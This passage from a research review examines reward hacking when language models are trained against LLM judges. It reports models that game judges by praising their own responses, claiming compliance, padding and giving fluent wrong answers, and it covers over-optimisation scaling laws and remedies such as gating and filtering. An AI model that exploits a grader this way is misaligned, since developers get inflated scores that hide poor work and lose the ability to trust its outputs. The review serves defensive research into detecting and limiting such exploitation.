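Adding the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on the skill the training was meant to improve by almost 10 points, compared with training on the judge alone. But the same model scored higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained without a bonus. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also prefers self-praise. If so, a developer who relied on a judge to detect the damage would have missed it.

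The model took about 116 steps to start exploiting the bonus for words and 478 to start exploiting the one for self-praise. The effect of a bias appeared sooner when the rewarded feature was usually more common in good answers, because training reinforced the two together. A fourth bonus, for phrases of blessing, had no effect on the instruction data during the run, probably because the model hardly ever wrote them. A short training run can therefore look safe because it ended before the model began exploiting the flaw. These biases were deliberate and fixed in size, so the results show what a consistent error can do, not how large the errors of ordinary judges are.

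### Fewer soft constraints and no impossible prompts

Zeng and colleagues propose a remedy in two steps:

1. Train briefly on all the prompts, for example for five passes over the data, and drop any prompt on which no response ever earns a reward.
2. Keep at most one soft constraint on each remaining prompt.

The second step follows from their finding that judges do better with a single constraint. Adding a second soft constraint lowered the share of violations caught by 5.6 points and precision by 2.5 points. The second step also saves computing, because the judge has less to check. On the 32-billion-parameter model, each training step took 8.23 minutes, compared with 19.63 with the full mixture.

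On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two steps together raised the average benchmark score from 51.56 to 64.79, compared with 57.26 for the unfiltered mixture. The 32-billion-parameter model's average rose from 61.98 to 70.55. The smaller model's scores on school mathematics and writing barely changed, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by 1.4 points.

Filtering alone raised the smaller model's score to 62.73, which is 11.2 points of the 13.2-point gain. The limit on soft constraints added only 2. The filter doesn't target the judge's errors, although the researchers present it as a way to make the reward more precise. An impossible prompt stays in if the judge wrongly passes one response to it. The filter may help mainly because it removes prompts the model can't learn from, as the difficulty filter of Guo and colleagues probably did. The remedy is therefore a good way to choose prompts,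 but most of its gain is weak evidence about how reliable judges are.

### Over-optimisation, from 2022 to now

Older research on reward models concerns general quality, which is closer to what the second signal is meant to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how training against an imperfect reward model goes wrong. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model against a small reward model and tracked its score from the large one, which they called the gold score.

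The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from where it started. α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

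With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72 and returns to zero when d is 7.39. Under the formula, the gain returns to zero at e (about 2.72) times the peak distance whatever the constants, if the fit holds that far.

Larger reward models and those with more training data reached higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model was hardly better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that policy, and acted like stopping early. Using an early checkpoint, as the original Tulu 3 recipe did, is reasonable when the true score peaks and then falls, as long as the developer can measure that score well enough to see the peak.

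*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It fitted the formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true score. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is a theoretical treatment that relates the safe amount of drift to the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, they got runaway repetition, a similar failure with a different proxy.

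Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the experiment with current LLM judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the trained judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge scored the general quality of responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained three language models for up to 1,200 steps with these scores as the only reward.

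Judges that gave a score without first reasoning led to gaming in every case. Most of the policies reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. A larger judge gave a higher peak gold score and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Neither did a drift penalty or a rubric written by the gold judge.

Policies trained with judges that reasoned before judging kept improving on the gold score. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that in the case they examined most closely, the model had largely stopped doing the task and was inflating its score by claiming that its own response was good. The gold judge accepted these claims even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge on Arena-Hard, also preferred this model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

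Agreement with the gold judge didn't predict which judges would be safe to train against. A 14-billion-parameter judge with a rubric and no reasoning scored 89.72 out of 100 for agreement, but the gold score of the policy trained against it collapsed. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.94, and its policy's gold score rose. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that a reward model's accuracy on fixed tests may not match its usefulness in reinforcement learning. The same caution applies to the figures from Zeng and colleagues and IF-RewardBench, since a low score is a good reason to distrust a judge but a high score doesn't show that it will stay reliable in training.

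*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found the same gap on mathematics problems, where the right answer is known. Wang trained a half-billion-parameter model against a 3-billion-parameter judge that couldn't see the correct answers. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The wrong answers it accepted were fluent worked solutions with a mistake in them. Better judges were exploited less, but accuracy didn't clearly improve with any of them. The models are tiny and arithmetic isn't a measure of answer quality, so the exact figures won't carry over to constraint training.

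### Length, confidence and claims of compliance

Length is the best-known bias in judges and reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models have favoured longer responses regardless of content since they were first used on language models, and that current ones also favour overconfident answers and answers that agree with the user. Correcting for length alone tends to push the model towards agreeing with the user and sounding confident.

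Reward models can be biased toward longer or shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems. One older model picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the longer of the two and 49.5% when it was the shorter. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was shorter, and one of them picked it 81.2% of the time when it was shorter and 56.2% when it was longer.

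In constraint training, a reward model biased toward long responses will tend to reward padding, and one biased toward short responses may score stubs too highly. A developer can find the direction of a particular model's bias with a few hundred pairs of the kind used in that test.

Claims of compliance are a more direct threat to instruction following. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counted them in several models' responses to the 541 IFEval prompts. The base policy ended 10 responses with a summary or self-assessment, 1 of which claimed that the response met the instructions. After training with one rubric-based reward, 133 responses ended this way and 56 of them claimed compliance. Models trained with other rewards each ended at most 23 responses with a summary or self-assessment, so using a judge doesn't inevitably cause this behavior.

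The habit of adding text around the answer also made the model break constraints that it could otherwise meet. It failed 63% of the capitalisation constraints, but its IFEval score rose by 12 points under the loose criterion, which ignores the first or last line. The errors were therefore mostly in the added text. A strict code check would have caught them, but a loose one would have missed many. A developer who runs a checker before a judge should probably use the strict version in training, even if it fails some responses with harmless additions.

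*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how judges of AI agents also prefer long, fluent and confident answers, and argues that passing a failure is worse than failing a success. Some responses fool judges without answering the prompt. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that training first exploits those that the model already writes often and the judge often accepts. In their mathematics runs, this happened only on hard prompts, where a wrongly accepted response may be the only one in its group to earn any reward, which gives it a large advantage.

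### Should an imprecise judge be in the reward?

On this evidence, there is a fairly good case for keeping imprecise judges out of the reward for soft constraints. A developer can leave out prompts with soft constraints, train on hard constraints and lose little on the benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues used, while saving most of the computing. But their mixed training did about as well as training on hard constraints alone, and better on two of the four models. Their reward multiplies the verdicts, so a pass from the judge could not earn reward for a response that failed a code check on the same prompt. The mixed-training result is evidence that a judge with poor recall does limited harm when it can only take reward away.

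Leaving out the quality score is a different decision, because code can't replace it. In the runs of Yoon and colleagues, answers got much worse without it, and a small judge bonus prevented most of the loss. Judging is also easier here than with soft constraints, because it is much more obvious that the answer "config" doesn't explain a piece of code than whether a tone is friendly enough. Guo and colleagues found that even a 7-billion-parameter judge sharply reduced crude shortcuts.

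A gate limits the damage from a judge's random errors. If the judge wrongly gives the bonus to a keyword list that has passed the check, the list earns the same reward as a good answer, as it would without a judge. If the judge wrongly denies the bonus to a good answer, the answer still earns the full reward for passing the check. Under a veto, it would lose that reward too.

A gate protects much less against judge errors that the model can learn to cause. Once every response in a group passes the check, even a small bonus determines the whole update, and a response that earns the bonus by praising itself gains as much as one that earns it with a good answer. Self-praise also adds words, so it can help a response meet a minimum length. The results from Liu, Yu and colleagues are the most worrying for this use because their judges graded general quality. But those judges supplied the whole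 reward, with no checker, and nobody has run the same experiment with a gate.

A gated judge seems worth using against empty answers, as long as someone reads the responses during training. Developers most need to know how often the judge gives the bonus to responses that pass the check but don't answer the request. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues measured this. People could label a few hundred such responses from the start of a run and a few hundred from the end. If the judge's error rate rises between the two, the model has probably started to exploit the judge.
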